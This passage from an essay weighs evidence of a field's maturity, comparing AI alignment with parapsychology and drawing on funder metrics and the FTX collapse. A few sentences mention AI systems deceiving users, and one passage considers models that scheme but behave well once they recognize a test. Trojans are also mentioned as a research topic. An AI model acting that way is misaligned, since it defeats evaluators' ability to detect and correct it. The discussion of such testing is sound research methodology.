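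| Walleczek and colleagues, study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Walleczek and colleagues, study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

With 37,836 trials, chance results typically vary by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so an effect as large as Bem's would have been obvious. The study could still have missed a much smaller one. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that if people's true success rate were 50.2%, the method would wrongly indicate no effect more than half the time.

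The second study by Walleczek and colleagues shows how such a literature can grow. In the first study, people had done slightly worse than chance, so the researchers predicted the same result for the second and found it, at a conventional level of statistical significance. They could have announced that people use precognition to avoid erotic pictures. Instead, they ran a third, larger study, and the effect disappeared.

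These projects all repeated a single experiment, so they can't rule out every kind of psi. *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* also found evidence against a related claim, that people unconsciously avoid unpleasant pictures the computer hasn't chosen yet. The data from its 2,004 participants were about four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one.

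Parapsychologists reply that psychology has trouble with replication too. Chris Roe, then president of the Parapsychological Association, argued in 2016 that his field's record was no worse. Many psychological findings have failed to replicate, but some have held up under strict tests. Kekecs and colleagues cite a project that repeated 21 social science experiments and confirmed 13 of them.

Many critics think that biased methods and selective publication explain all of parapsychology's positive results. Kekecs and colleagues point out that, if the critics are right, these faults can produce a whole field of findings about something that doesn't exist. A long list of published results would then be weak evidence of maturity in any field with similar practices, including parts of alignment.

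### The government's remote viewers

American military and intelligence agencies also funded parapsychology, and they had practical reasons to care whether it worked. From the early 1970s to 1995, they spent about $20 million on *remote viewing*, in which people try to describe distant places or hidden pictures. Much of the research took place at SRI International in California. In many of the experiments, a judge ranked five pictures, one of which was the real target, by how well they matched the viewer's description. If the descriptions contained no information about the targets, judges would rank the right picture first a fifth of the time.

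In 1995 the CIA commissioned an evaluation of the programme, by then called Stargate, and two outside experts reviewed the experiments. Jessica Utts, a statistician, concluded that the evidence had established psychic functioning by the standards of other sciences, and that researchers should stop trying to prove it and study how it worked. Ray Hyman, a psychologist, agreed that the results of the recent experiments were too strong to be due to chance. But he thought undetected flaws might explain them, partly because the director of the research had also judged the matches. He wanted independent laboratories to repeat the work before drawing that conclusion.

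Both experts were already involved in the debate. The Parapsychological Association had made Utts its representative to the AAAS in 1990, and Hyman was a prominent sceptic. Parapsychologists had already complained about him after a review of research of interest to the US Army, which covered their field in the National Academies' chapter *Paranormal Phenomena*. In *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*, they objected that the review's two main evaluators of parapsychology, Hyman and Alcock, were committed opponents and that the review covered less than a tenth of the field's research.

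The CIA programme's evaluators also found that remote viewing had never produced information that guided an intelligence operation, and the government closed the programme. It had lasted more than twenty years without convincing most scientists. Officials could sensibly have funded it even if they doubted it, because it was cheap by military standards and they knew the Soviet Union was interested.

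### Exclusion or failure

In *The Construction of the Paranormal* (1979), the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch studied how scientists keep such a field out, without trying to decide whether psi was real. They distinguished the formal side of science, such as experiments and journal articles, from the informal side, such as gossip, publicity and decisions about funding and jobs. Parapsychologists had worked hard to meet the formal standards. Collins and Pinch argued that critics often responded with tactics that wouldn't normally count as scientific argument, including flat disbelief, ridicule and accusations of fraud without evidence.

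In one of the clearest examples, George Price argued in *Science* in 1955 that fraud was a more likely explanation for ESP results than ESP, and described how the British researcher Samuel Soal could have faked a famous series of experiments. Price had no evidence that Soal had done so, and the method he described required several accomplices. He apologized to Soal and Rhine in the same journal in 1972. In 1978, another researcher found signs that Soal had manipulated his data, though by a different method.

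The episode supports Collins and Pinch, because *Science* had published an accusation that would have been unacceptable if made against an ordinary chemist. It also suggests that Price was right to be suspicious. Betty Markwick, a parapsychologist, found the evidence against Soal by examining his records, so the field could sometimes correct itself.

Alcock argued that parapsychology lacked acceptance because, after a century, it hadn't produced a single reliable demonstration of psi. He also thought the definition of psi was partly to blame. Parapsychologists define psi as whatever can't be explained by the known senses and muscles, so a phenomenon stops counting as psi as soon as someone explains it. This happened with bats, whose ability to find their way in the dark seemed mysterious until biologists discovered that they used echoes.

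Some parapsychologists believe that a sceptical experimenter can suppress psi, so they can attribute a failed replication to the experimenter. Thomas Rabeyron, one of Bem's co-authors, asks in *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* (2020) whether the scientific method suits psi at all. If it doesn't, it's hard to see what could count as solving the field's main problem.

Exclusion and failed replications may both help explain why parapsychology lacks acceptance. Critics did treat parapsychologists unfairly at times, which probably deprived the field of money, jobs and talented recruits. But exclusion doesn't explain the Transparent Psi Project's null result very well, because believers helped to design the study. On present evidence, the failure to replicate is the better explanation.

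### How far the comparison goes

Parapsychology shows that a field can gain affiliation without acceptance, but this one case does not show how often that happens. Most of the AAAS's 300 or so affiliates presumably represented ordinary sciences and professions, so affiliation may still be some evidence of maturity. Its value as evidence depends on how much more likely a mature field is to be affiliated than an immature one (the likelihood ratio).

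The comparison with alignment also has an important limit, because parapsychologists and their critics disagree about whether the field's central effect exists. Even people who think alignment research is badly run can see AI systems deceive users or exploit flaws in their instructions. The argument in alignment is about why this happens, how serious it could become and what would prevent it. If an alignment method fails, there is still a real problem to work on, whereas parapsychology may not have one.

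Alignment research is more like parapsychology where it makes claims about systems that nobody has built yet. Some alignment researchers also explain negative results in a way that resembles the claim that a sceptical experimenter suppresses psi. If a test finds no sign that a model is scheming against its users, they can say that the model recognized the test and behaved well on purpose. This may be true, and unlike an experimenter's effect on psi, it can be studied by changing how obvious the test is. But researchers should say beforehand what result would convince them that the model isn't scheming.

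## Which signs of maturity money can buy

Parapsychology and molecular biology both have journals, but only molecular biology has convinced most other scientists. So having a journal doesn't prove that a field is mature. It may still be some evidence, but it is weaker evidence the more often immature fields have journals too.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest with odds. A probability of 25% is the same as odds of 1 to 3, because the claim is true in one case for every three in which it is false. The rule is:

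odds after seeing a marker = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of finding the marker in a mature field divided by the probability of finding it in an immature one.

Suppose someone thinks a field has a 25% chance of being mature, then learns that it has a journal. If 90% of mature fields and 10% of immature ones have journals, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds that the field is mature rise from 1:3 to 9:3, which is a probability of 75%.

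If a patron starts enough journals that 80% of immature fields have one, the ratio falls to 90/80, or 1.125, and finding a journal raises the probability of maturity only from 25% to about 27%. The lack of a journal also becomes less informative, since it lowers the probability only to about 14%, compared with about 4% without the patron.

These percentages are only illustrations, and nobody seems to know the real ones. To estimate them, a historian would need a list of fields that patrons had funded, including those that disappeared, and a way to judge each field's maturity without looking at its journals. Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy are a start, since they record who paid for each field and whether the philanthropists were active or passive. But there are few of them, and they examine growth rather than maturity.

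The calculation still helps in choosing which fields to compare alignment with. The right comparison is with other fields that had a rich patron, because an immature field with a patron can easily get a journal. Comparing alignment with academic fields in general would make its institutions look like stronger evidence of maturity than they are.

### Five markers from one decision

People who argue that a field is mature usually point to several markers, such as its fellowships, courses, journal, society and prizes. Suppose each of these has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, meaning that among equally mature fields, those with one marker are no more likely to have another, the ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243. Someone who was 25% sure that the field is mature should then be almost 99% sure.

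But the markers aren't independent if one patron pays for all of them. Suppose a patron funds 60% of mature fields and 20% of immature ones, always pays for all five markers, and is their only source. Any field with the fellowship then has the other four as well. The likelihood ratio for all five is therefore 60/20, or 3, the same as for one alone, and the probability that the field is mature rises only to 50%.

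In this example, the ratio of 3 comes entirely from the patron's skill at choosing fields, so the first grant announcement would be as informative as the finished institutions. Some patrons do choose this way, as Warren Weaver did when he preferred established sciences to biophysics. A patron who chooses a field because its problem seems urgent may fund it at any stage, and the ratio could then be close to 1.

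Real cases lie in between, because the markers also depend on how other people respond to what the patron buys. A donor can pay a journal's editors, but researchers who could publish elsewhere decide whether to send it their best papers. If each of the other four markers contributes a ratio of 1.2 for reasons like this, the combined ratio is about 6, and the probability rises to about 67%. That is a reasonable amount of evidence, but far less than a ratio of 243 would provide.

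### How much control a patron has

Patrons have much more control over some markers than others.

| Marker | What money does | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Buys them | Arthur Koestler's bequest paid for a chair in parapsychology |
| Fellowships | Buys them | Rockefeller's Memorial supported fellows who disagreed about how to do economics |
| Courses | Buys them | Ford paid for courses in mathematics for social scientists |
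| Venues | Buys them | The Macy Foundation held ten conferences on cybernetics |
| Societies | Buys the launch, influences membership | The American Society for Cybernetics had government help but usually fewer than 400 members |
| Prizes | Buys them | The Parapsychology Foundation offered prizes |
| Citations | Influences them | Cognitive science journals drew closer in their citations, while degree programmes still had little in common |
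| Shared vocabulary | Influences it strongly | "Behavioral sciences" spread before Ford had defined it |
| Agreed problems | Influences them | Yale's Institute of Human Relations had a common theory for as long as its grant lasted |
| Replicated results | Only pays for the attempt | The Transparent Psi Project repeated Bem's experiment and found no effect |
| Successful predictions | Only pays for the attempt | Later experiments contradicted most of Clark Hull's laws of learning |
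| Use by outsiders | Only pays for the attempt, unless the patron also pays the outsiders | Remote viewing cost about $20 million and never guided an intelligence operation |

One case per marker is weak evidence, and other cases would complicate some rows. For example, the phage group agreed on its problems with very little money, so such agreement doesn't require a patron.

Citations, shared vocabulary and agreed problems are the hardest signs to interpret, because money affects them indirectly, through who gets hired and what applicants write. A larger field will also produce more citations even if its work gets no better, because more people are writing papers. Citations from researchers whom the patron doesn't support are therefore better evidence of maturity than the total count.

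### The price of changing a scientist's subject

Patrons may have less influence over which problems scientists work on than Raymond Fosdick feared. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists reacted when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked for proposals on particular topics. Myers found that it takes a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to work on even slightly different topics.

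Scientists mostly applied when the topic was close to their existing work, and the size of the budget mattered much less, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Estimates of the price of changing research direction differ. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints the abstract of an earlier draft, which said that a qualitatively small change took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, from the advocacy group American Council on Science and Health, gives a premium of about 65%. The two figures may refer to changes of different sizes. The general finding that switching is expensive is safer to rely on than either number.

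If alignment is similar, a funding call probably doesn't turn many established scientists into alignment researchers. When papers on a topic multiply soon after a call, most of the people writing them were probably already working on something close to it, or are newcomers with no earlier subject to give up. This gives some support to critics who suspect relabelling, because writing a new introduction takes much less work than starting a new research programme. It also helps the field's defenders, because if a senior researcher moves to a distant subject for an ordinary grant, money is unlikely to be the whole reason.

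Many NIH scientists have laboratories and equipment built around one subject, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often change subjects and keep the same computers. Switching subjects may therefore be easier in alignment, which would give its funders more influence than Myers found.

The American Council on Science and Health reports that the targeted grants led to 16% to 24% more publications but no better ones, judging by the journals they appeared in. Myers is more positive about the grants' value for money, because the scientists who pursued them seem to have been more productive. The number of papers is therefore a sign of maturity that a patron can influence with money.

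According to the same summary, many researchers went back to their main interests when the award ended. If so, the grants changed their work without changing their interests, and nobody could have seen this while the money lasted.

### What is left when the patron leaves

The exit test is meant to reveal this difference by checking whether a marker survives after its patron stops paying. While the patron pays, an institute can stay open even if nobody needs its work. Afterwards, somebody else has to want it enough to pay. If 80% of institutes in mature fields and 40% of those in immature fields survived a patron's departure, survival would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of maturity.

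The ratio would be close to 1 for an institute that survives on the patron's endowment, like the Center for Advanced Study, or on money from a second patron with the same beliefs.

Closure can be just as misleading. Scientific American's *U.S. science is in chaos* describes AXIS, a proposed NASA mission that ended after nearly ten years of work because the team's plan would have cost too much and taken too long. Its leader, the astronomer Chris Reynolds, said, "We were just starved to death." Yet astronomy is one of the most mature sciences. If severe cuts close 70% of projects in mature fields and 80% in immature ones, a project in a mature field is about 0.9 times as likely to close as one in an immature field, so a closure is very weak evidence that a field is immature.

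It is often better to follow the research than the organization. When the Rockefeller Foundation shifted its funding away from molecular biology, for example, people in many countries were still using the methods it had helped to spread.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Alignment went through a forced exit test in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund had opened that February, mostly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Fortune (2022) reports that his wealth once reached an estimated $22 billion or more.

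The fund spent quickly. It planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). It had given more than 100 people their own budgets, and they had made 168 of these grants. On 11 November FTX filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff announced that they had resigned and that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its commitments.

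FTX's collapse was in one respect a better test than most losses of funding. Patrons often leave a field because its results disappoint them, which makes it hard to tell whether the field suffered from the loss of money or from its own failures. FTX collapsed because of fraud, which was unrelated to the results of the fund's grantees.

Alignment research lost less funding in FTX's collapse than the headlines suggested. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations, according to a New York Times report summarized in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* (2022), but $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic. The database of 323 events in AI safety lists $18.7 million in grants from FTX's Future Fund, and its compiler estimates the true total at about $32 million.

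Individuals suffered the clearest losses. Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate at Cambridge in the philosophy of computer science, expecting a $158,000 grant from the fund. It never arrived, and the college set a deadline of 31 January to find other money. Kettnaker couldn't find any, so he asked the college to hold the place and left the next day. Open Philanthropy later spent $753,162 helping the fund's individual grantees with career changes. These departures are poor evidence of the quality of the research, since a student without an income may have to leave however good the thesis is.

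Some groups also had to give money back. Effective Ventures, a charity that hosted several effective altruist projects, reached a settlement with FTX's estate. A reply in *habryka's quick takes*, a forum thread, says that the American part of the settlement mainly concerned money for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, plus $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. It adds that the settlement wouldn't leave Atlas short of money.

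Atlas later closed, and its staff said this was partly because its funding had changed, but also because the programme had achieved less than they expected and some of them wanted to work on AI safety. Someone who knew only that Atlas had lost a patron and closed would have missed the other two reasons.

The larger AI safety organizations mostly survived. The only closure the database lists for 2022 and 2023 is the fund itself, though the compiler could easily have missed closures of small groups. Redwood Research, which had received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, carried on. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million in 2023, about half what it gave the year before.

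The number of AI safety papers more than doubled, from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and the resulting surge of interest in AI may have hidden a lot of damage from the bankruptcy. These totals cannot show how the field would have managed without that surge.

### Who replaced the money

Most of the obvious help came from Open Philanthropy, the field's other large funder. It invited the fund's grantees in AI risk, biosecurity and community-building to apply for support, but warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them.

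Open Philanthropy also had less to spend, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, and it paused most new longtermist funding commitments while it worked out a stricter standard. Holden Karnofsky's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) describes how staff ranked nearly all the grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from funders linked to FTX. About 40% of its own grantmaking, by value, would have met the new standard, and a further 30% would have done so under certain conditions. Karnofsky said the rest weren't bad grants, because the standard had risen as other money disappeared and more people needed support.

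Because of the ranking, one patron's staff judged some of another's choices, which is a little more informative than a patron judging only its own. But both patrons belonged to effective altruism and had similar ideas about which problems mattered. Both also depended on technology fortunes, which fell in the same year. Two patrons this closely linked may protect a field less than two independent ones would, much as five markers from one patron are weaker evidence than five from independent sources.

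Money for AI then recovered, while some related fields did worse. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first concluded that effective altruist grantmaking had fallen steadily since 2022, but withdrew this after adding more donors. In a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, it found more money for AI and about the same as before for other long-term risks. This puzzled a commenter, because several organizations that study other catastrophes had shrunk. One of them, ALLFED, which works on feeding people after global disasters, had to cut back heavily. If researchers on AI and on food supply had similar evidence for their claims, the difference in their funding would mostly reflect what donors wanted to fund.

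So alignment passed this exit test, but the test was easy because the fund had existed for only nine months and the field's largest patron stayed. The field would find it much harder to manage without that patron, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

Nobody should want a large withdrawal of funding just to learn from it, but smaller withdrawals could be informative. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, has stopped funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. Someone could check which of the affected projects found new funders, whether the new funders' beliefs differed from those of Good Ventures, and whether anyone still uses the results of the projects that closed.

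### Paying for a test and paying for its outcome

A defender of field-building can object that results cost money too. Biologists needed ultracentrifuges, and the Transparent Psi Project needed auditors. If a journal is weaker evidence of maturity because a patron paid for it, a replicated result should also be weaker evidence when a patron paid for the experiment, however well the experiment was done.

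By Bayes' rule, a patron's money weakens a marker as evidence of maturity only if it makes the marker more common in immature fields relative to mature ones. A patron who pays for a journal can be fairly sure of getting one, but paying for an honest experiment doesn't guarantee a favorable result.

Suppose an experiment detects a real effect 90% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is none. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18, in favour of the effect. That ratio is the same whether the funder is a government, a company or a donor who badly wants the effect to exist.

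A published success is weaker evidence if the donor pays for 20 such experiments and the researchers publish only a success. If there is no effect and each experiment has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the effect is real, at least one success is practically certain. The researchers are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to have a success to publish when the effect is real as when it isn't. Nobody has invented any data, but the donor has come close to buying the outcome, perhaps without realizing it.

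A donor can have a similar influence more slowly by renewing the grants of people who report success and dropping the rest. Researchers will learn to choose experiments that are likely to work, or to stop looking for problems once they have a good result. The usual protections are to choose the method in advance, publish every attempt and pay the same whatever the result. Donors can insist on all of these, so their money can also make results more trustworthy.

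However, the objection is right about missing results, which are weak evidence against an idea if nobody has paid for a fair test of it. Supporters of infra-Bayesianism can reasonably make this defence for now. It becomes less convincing as funding grows, because an idea with a hundred well-funded researchers has had a much better chance to produce results than one with five.

Some claims in alignment are about AI systems that nobody has built, so money cannot yet buy a direct test of them. For now, patrons can pay only for arguments and for experiments on existing models, and the results may not carry over to those future systems. Patrons could at least fund critics of the claims as well as supporters, and renew both groups' grants on the same terms. If the critics then came to accept the claims, their change of mind would be hard to attribute to the funding.

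## How funders measure success

A funder that wants to know whether a field is maturing has to measure something its money doesn't directly produce. Most measures funders use record growth. A few try to value research, but they depend on someone's opinion of which research matters.

### Two checklists

*The Strong Field Framework* (2009), a widely used checklist, divides the strength of a field into five components. Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits and foundations, wrote it for the James Irvine Foundation in California. A later Bridgespan report, *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020), describes five slightly different components, based on a study of more than 35 fields.

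| Mainly about | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowledge base; standards of practice | Knowledge base |
| People | Leadership and grassroots support | Actors |
| Coordination | Shared identity | Field-level agenda; infrastructure |
| Money and policy | Funding and supporting policy | Resources |

Even the knowledge components partly measure growth. In the 2009 version, "knowledge base" includes a community of researchers and ways to publish and debate findings, both of which a donor can fund. "Standards of practice" includes training and credentials. Of the twelve items on the full checklist, only one clearly concerns whether the field's methods work.

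Bridgespan also advised funders to define a field as narrowly as possible, so that its members would be more likely to agree on goals and practices. It gave foster care as an example of a field that is too broad because people in it disagree too much. This may be good advice for planning grants, but it would make agreement useless as a test of maturity. A funder who counted only the alignment researchers who expect gradual AI progress would find a lot of agreement because the others had been left out.

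Neither checklist was meant for sciences. Farnham and colleagues explicitly exclude academic subjects and cover only efforts to solve social problems. Progress on social problems, unlike progress on alignment, can often be checked against an outside number. In the United States, for example, the teenage pregnancy rate fell by 63% between 1990 and 2013. Researchers still debate how much of this was due to changing social norms or the economy, but they can measure the decline itself.

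### More papers, flat test scores

Even when funders have a numerical measure of success, it can rise or fall without a matching change in the field. From 2011 to 2023, the Heising-Simons Foundation made 194 grants, worth about $107 million, to improve how young children learn mathematics. The grants paid for research, teaching materials and training, and one grantee put small learning areas in laundromats.

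*Evaluating Field-Level Progress Toward Systems Change* (Nothmann, Farnham and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of grant-funded work on early mathematics. Prominent early-education journals published 50 papers on the subject in the five years before 2012, and 304 from 2018 to 2022. Among grantees who answered a survey, 79% thought early mathematics had become a higher research priority, and 70% thought children in nurseries and similar settings were more likely to get meaningful mathematics than ten years earlier. But the mathematics scores of American fourth-graders (aged nine or ten) stayed flat or fell.

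The scores don't show that the programme failed, because the pandemic disrupted schools and, as Nothmann and colleagues reasonably argue, one foundation can't be expected to change national results. The survey is too weak to show that the programme succeeded. The respondents had received the foundation's money, and they had to remember what the field was like a decade earlier because nobody had recorded it at the time. Comparing children who used the new materials with similar children who didn't would have been more informative than the scores or the survey.

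### Hewlett and conflict resolution

The Hewlett Foundation's work on conflict resolution, the use of negotiation, mediation and diplomacy to settle disputes, is a closer parallel to alignment because the foundation funded theory as well as practice. According to the foundation's *Supporting the Study and Practice of Conflict Resolution*, the programme began in 1984 and spent $160 million over twenty years, in almost 900 grants to more than 320 organizations. Hewlett and other large foundations helped build 18 university centres, as well as practitioner groups and professional associations to connect them.

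In 2009, Bridgespan used Hewlett's conflict resolution programme as an example of field-building. It quoted Hewlett's report, which said the grants had supported "virtually every aspect of today's conflict resolution field". This is a claim about the field's growth, and it is probably fair.

In the last years of its grantmaking in the field, which ended in 2004, Hewlett also paid people to work out what the field knew. In 2002 its theory centres held a conference to challenge scholars to create theories for new needs, according to the CUNY Dispute Resolution Consortium's *DRC Hewlett Theory Center Conference Proceedings*. The foundation's grant records *Hofstra University* and *Mediation Center for Dispute Resolution* list two later grants: $38,500 in June 2003 to assess the remaining gaps in the knowledge the theory centres had produced, and $150,000 in April 2004 for work on theory and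 practice, with an emphasis on creating a "canon of negotiation theory".

A funder leaving a field has good reasons to take stock, so the timing doesn't prove that Hewlett was worried. But a 1990 review of the gaps could have influenced fourteen years of grants, and by 2003 almost no grants were left to influence. In the early 2000s, Hewlett largely left individual programme staff to decide whether to evaluate their impact, according to the Center for Evaluation Innovation's *The Shaping of Evaluation at the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*.

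People in the field have disputed the optimistic account of its history. *Beyond Neutrality* argues that conflict resolution is in crisis because it has too often failed to deal seriously with conflict, and that it might not survive as an independent field. Teaching, at least, has survived, and Avruch (2013), in *Does Our Field Have a Centre?*, reflects on how ideas about what students need to know changed as the field grew and reacted to political events. George Mason University, home to one of Hewlett's theory centres, was still teaching the subject nine years after the foundation left. The field therefore passed the test of surviving a funder's exit there, but that doesn't show whether its theories were any good.

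### Counting careers

AI safety programmes mostly count people and what they produce. A fellowship like MATS or a course provider like BlueDot can follow its alumni and report how many changed careers, found jobs in AI safety or published papers. These figures are useful to a funder who thinks the field has too few people, but a funder can learn very little from them about whether those people agree on anything or have discovered anything.

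Counting alumni who work in the field can make a programme look much more effective than it is. Suppose a fellowship costs $3 million and 80 of its 100 fellows are working in AI safety two years later. The fellowship seems to have spent $37,500 per new researcher. But if 65 of them would have found such jobs anyway, it added only 15 researchers, at $200,000 each. A programme that picks the most committed applicants will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a rough estimate of the programme's effect.

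Surveys that ask researchers what influenced them have a similar problem. Someone might read a book, take a course and then do a fellowship, and truthfully tell each provider that it mattered, so three organizations would each count the same career among their results.

Some reports don't include costs. In its review of 2023, the Center for AI Safety reported more than 50 major media engagements, not including those about its public statement on AI risk, and noted that its director was on *Time*'s list of influential people in AI. A reader congratulated the organization and asked how much it had spent that year, to judge whether this was good value.

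### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had also commissioned a much more ambitious measure. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies it to events for researchers, and a companion analysis applies it to programmes for students. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of research done now by a machine learning scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

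For each participant, the formula is:

QARYs = S × A × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt, over 60 years

Here S is how much an hour of the person's work is worth compared with a scientist's, and A is ability. Inside the integral, h is time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity, d is a discount for later work, and s is the chance that the person is still in AI. The analysts calculate this with and without the programme, take the difference, and divide by the cost.

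The simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who works for 58 years on a topic with a relevance of 1. Without the programme, they would all work on topics with a relevance of 0. Ignoring discounts, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

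One of the published estimates, which include all the adjustments, is for paying a scientist to spend a year on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model. The scientist is assumed to be ten times as able as average, and CAIS considered the topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, so the year starts at 1 × 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs. Discounts reduce this to 84. At a cost of $500,000, that is about 170 QARYs per $1 million.

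| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist working on trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| CAIS's summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
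| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

On these figures, a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as a talented scientist. The party cost only about $15 a head, and many of the guests were professors. The analysts counted each professor as ten scientists, so even a very slight change in what the guests study adds up. They noted that social events are hard to expand, and said they wanted the numbers to inform decisions rather than determine them.

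Another analyst suggested simply estimating the cost of each new researcher, and used $30,000. If each new researcher produces 10 QARYs, $1 million buys about 333 QARYs, more than 17 times the estimate for CAIS's course. The programmes may well differ, but the assumptions could also explain a gap this large.

### Where the judgement enters

CAIS was open about how uncertain its inputs were. Most came from practitioners or its own staff, often after "a short moment of thought", and analysts then adjusted them to be consistent with each other. The organizers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to check theirs.

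The estimates depend most on how relevant a topic is judged to be. The analysts imagined a second prize, with a slightly smaller budget, for work on making AI systems averse to power, which CAIS considered ten times as relevant as trojans. Its estimated benefit was 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the trojans prize, though nobody had learned anything new about either subject. The analysts said that two plausible views of relevance could produce estimates of a programme's impact that differ a thousandfold.

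The discount for later research is also a judgement. CAIS treated research as worth 20% less with each year of delay, so a year of work eight years from now counts for about a sixth of a year today. Someone who thinks research will become 20% more valuable each year, because there will be better models to study, would count that later year as more than four years today. CAIS justified the discount by arguing that early work attracts other researchers. It suggested that interpretability might now have 20% more people if the field had started a year earlier. This makes growth part of the measure of quality, because CAIS values early research partly for enlarging the field.

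The calculation improves on counting alumni by trying to account for what would have happened anyway, but the result is still mostly a guess. For the trojan prize, the analysts assumed it would shift 2% of the research done by entrants other than engineers. There were roughly 200 entrants, many of them engineers, so that is equivalent to at most a few people changing subject. Such a small change would be hard to distinguish from chance in a follow-up survey.

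If research on trojans turned out to be a dead end, its score should fall to zero, because relevance is one of the factors multiplied together. But someone at CAIS would have to change the relevance number. Nothing the formula tracks about the participants, such as their hours or careers, would force that change. A year spent on a mistake counts as much as a year spent proving an important result on the same topic.

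It's still better to have these opinions written down. A critic can replace CAIS's relevance figures and see how the results change, which is impossible if a funder simply thinks a programme is promising. CAIS also published its code, and one reader who looked for the tenfold difference in ability reported finding only values of 1 in the files. CAIS's own discontinued summer course did badly under the method, which suggests the method wasn't just a way to flatter CAIS.

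### Why funders settle for indirect measures

Funders can reply that they often have to decide whether to renew a grant within a year or two, long before anyone knows whether the research was right. An institute that can't hire good people this year probably won't produce good results later, so it makes sense to look at hiring. Waiting for proof would also favour projects with quick results, which was Wentworth's complaint.

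One AI safety grantmaker said that cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly had to make qualitative best guesses. Another worried that groups would focus on whatever a funder counted. For example, advocates who earned points for meetings with congressional staff might arrange hundreds of useless ones.

This justifies using indirect measures for a while, but not leaving them unchecked forever. After ten years, a funder can check whether its early grants with good hiring and publication figures also produced results that other people use. If there is no connection, the figures were of little use, even as early signs.

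### Borrowing from older funders

In 2025 the head of an AI policy group that several funders had rejected argued in detail for written scoring. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness grants, where applicants knew the rules in advance. A housing project could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever couldn't be counted, and the organizers published the results.

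Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but weighed them "holistically". Staff at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller AI safety funder, gave each application a single score from −5 to +5.

The critic had an obvious stake, since his group had closed for lack of money and he wanted funders to spend more on political advocacy. Even so, written scores would make it harder for staff to favour familiar people without noticing. They would be less useful for judging research than for checking whether a shelter's beds are clean, because an alignment paper can meet every item on a list and still be wrong.

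Older foundations' habits of outside review may be more useful for evaluating research. Evaluators of the five-year Strong Field Project interviewed hundreds of people in five rounds and repeatedly surveyed who was working with whom, according to AEA365, a blog for evaluators. They also held "outsider-in" interviews with leaders from neighbouring areas. An alignment funder could similarly interview security researchers or statisticians about which alignment results they had used. Starting now would also provide the baseline that the early mathematics evaluation lacked.

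This would cost little by the standards of the field. In a review of its own practice, the Hewlett Foundation (2018) recommended spending 1.5% to 2% of its grant budget on evaluation and starting at least one evaluation of every strategy within three years. If Coefficient Giving followed that rule on $1 billion of commitments, it would spend $15 million to $20 million on evaluation, enough to pay for many attempts to reproduce alignment results.

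Funders could also publish their failures. Hewlett did so after a $20 million programme to improve poor neighbourhoods fell short, and Nonprofit Quarterly says the report was widely seen as candid and self-critical. It's easier to be candid if the funder has said beforehand what it expects. Longview Philanthropy says it already includes quantitative predictions when it recommends a grant. If it published these and scored them later, outsiders could see how good its judgement was. The predictions would have to be about knowledge, though, such as whether a group with no funding from the funder will reproduce the main result by 2028. Predicting that the institute will have 20 staff by then would test a hiring plan instead of the research.

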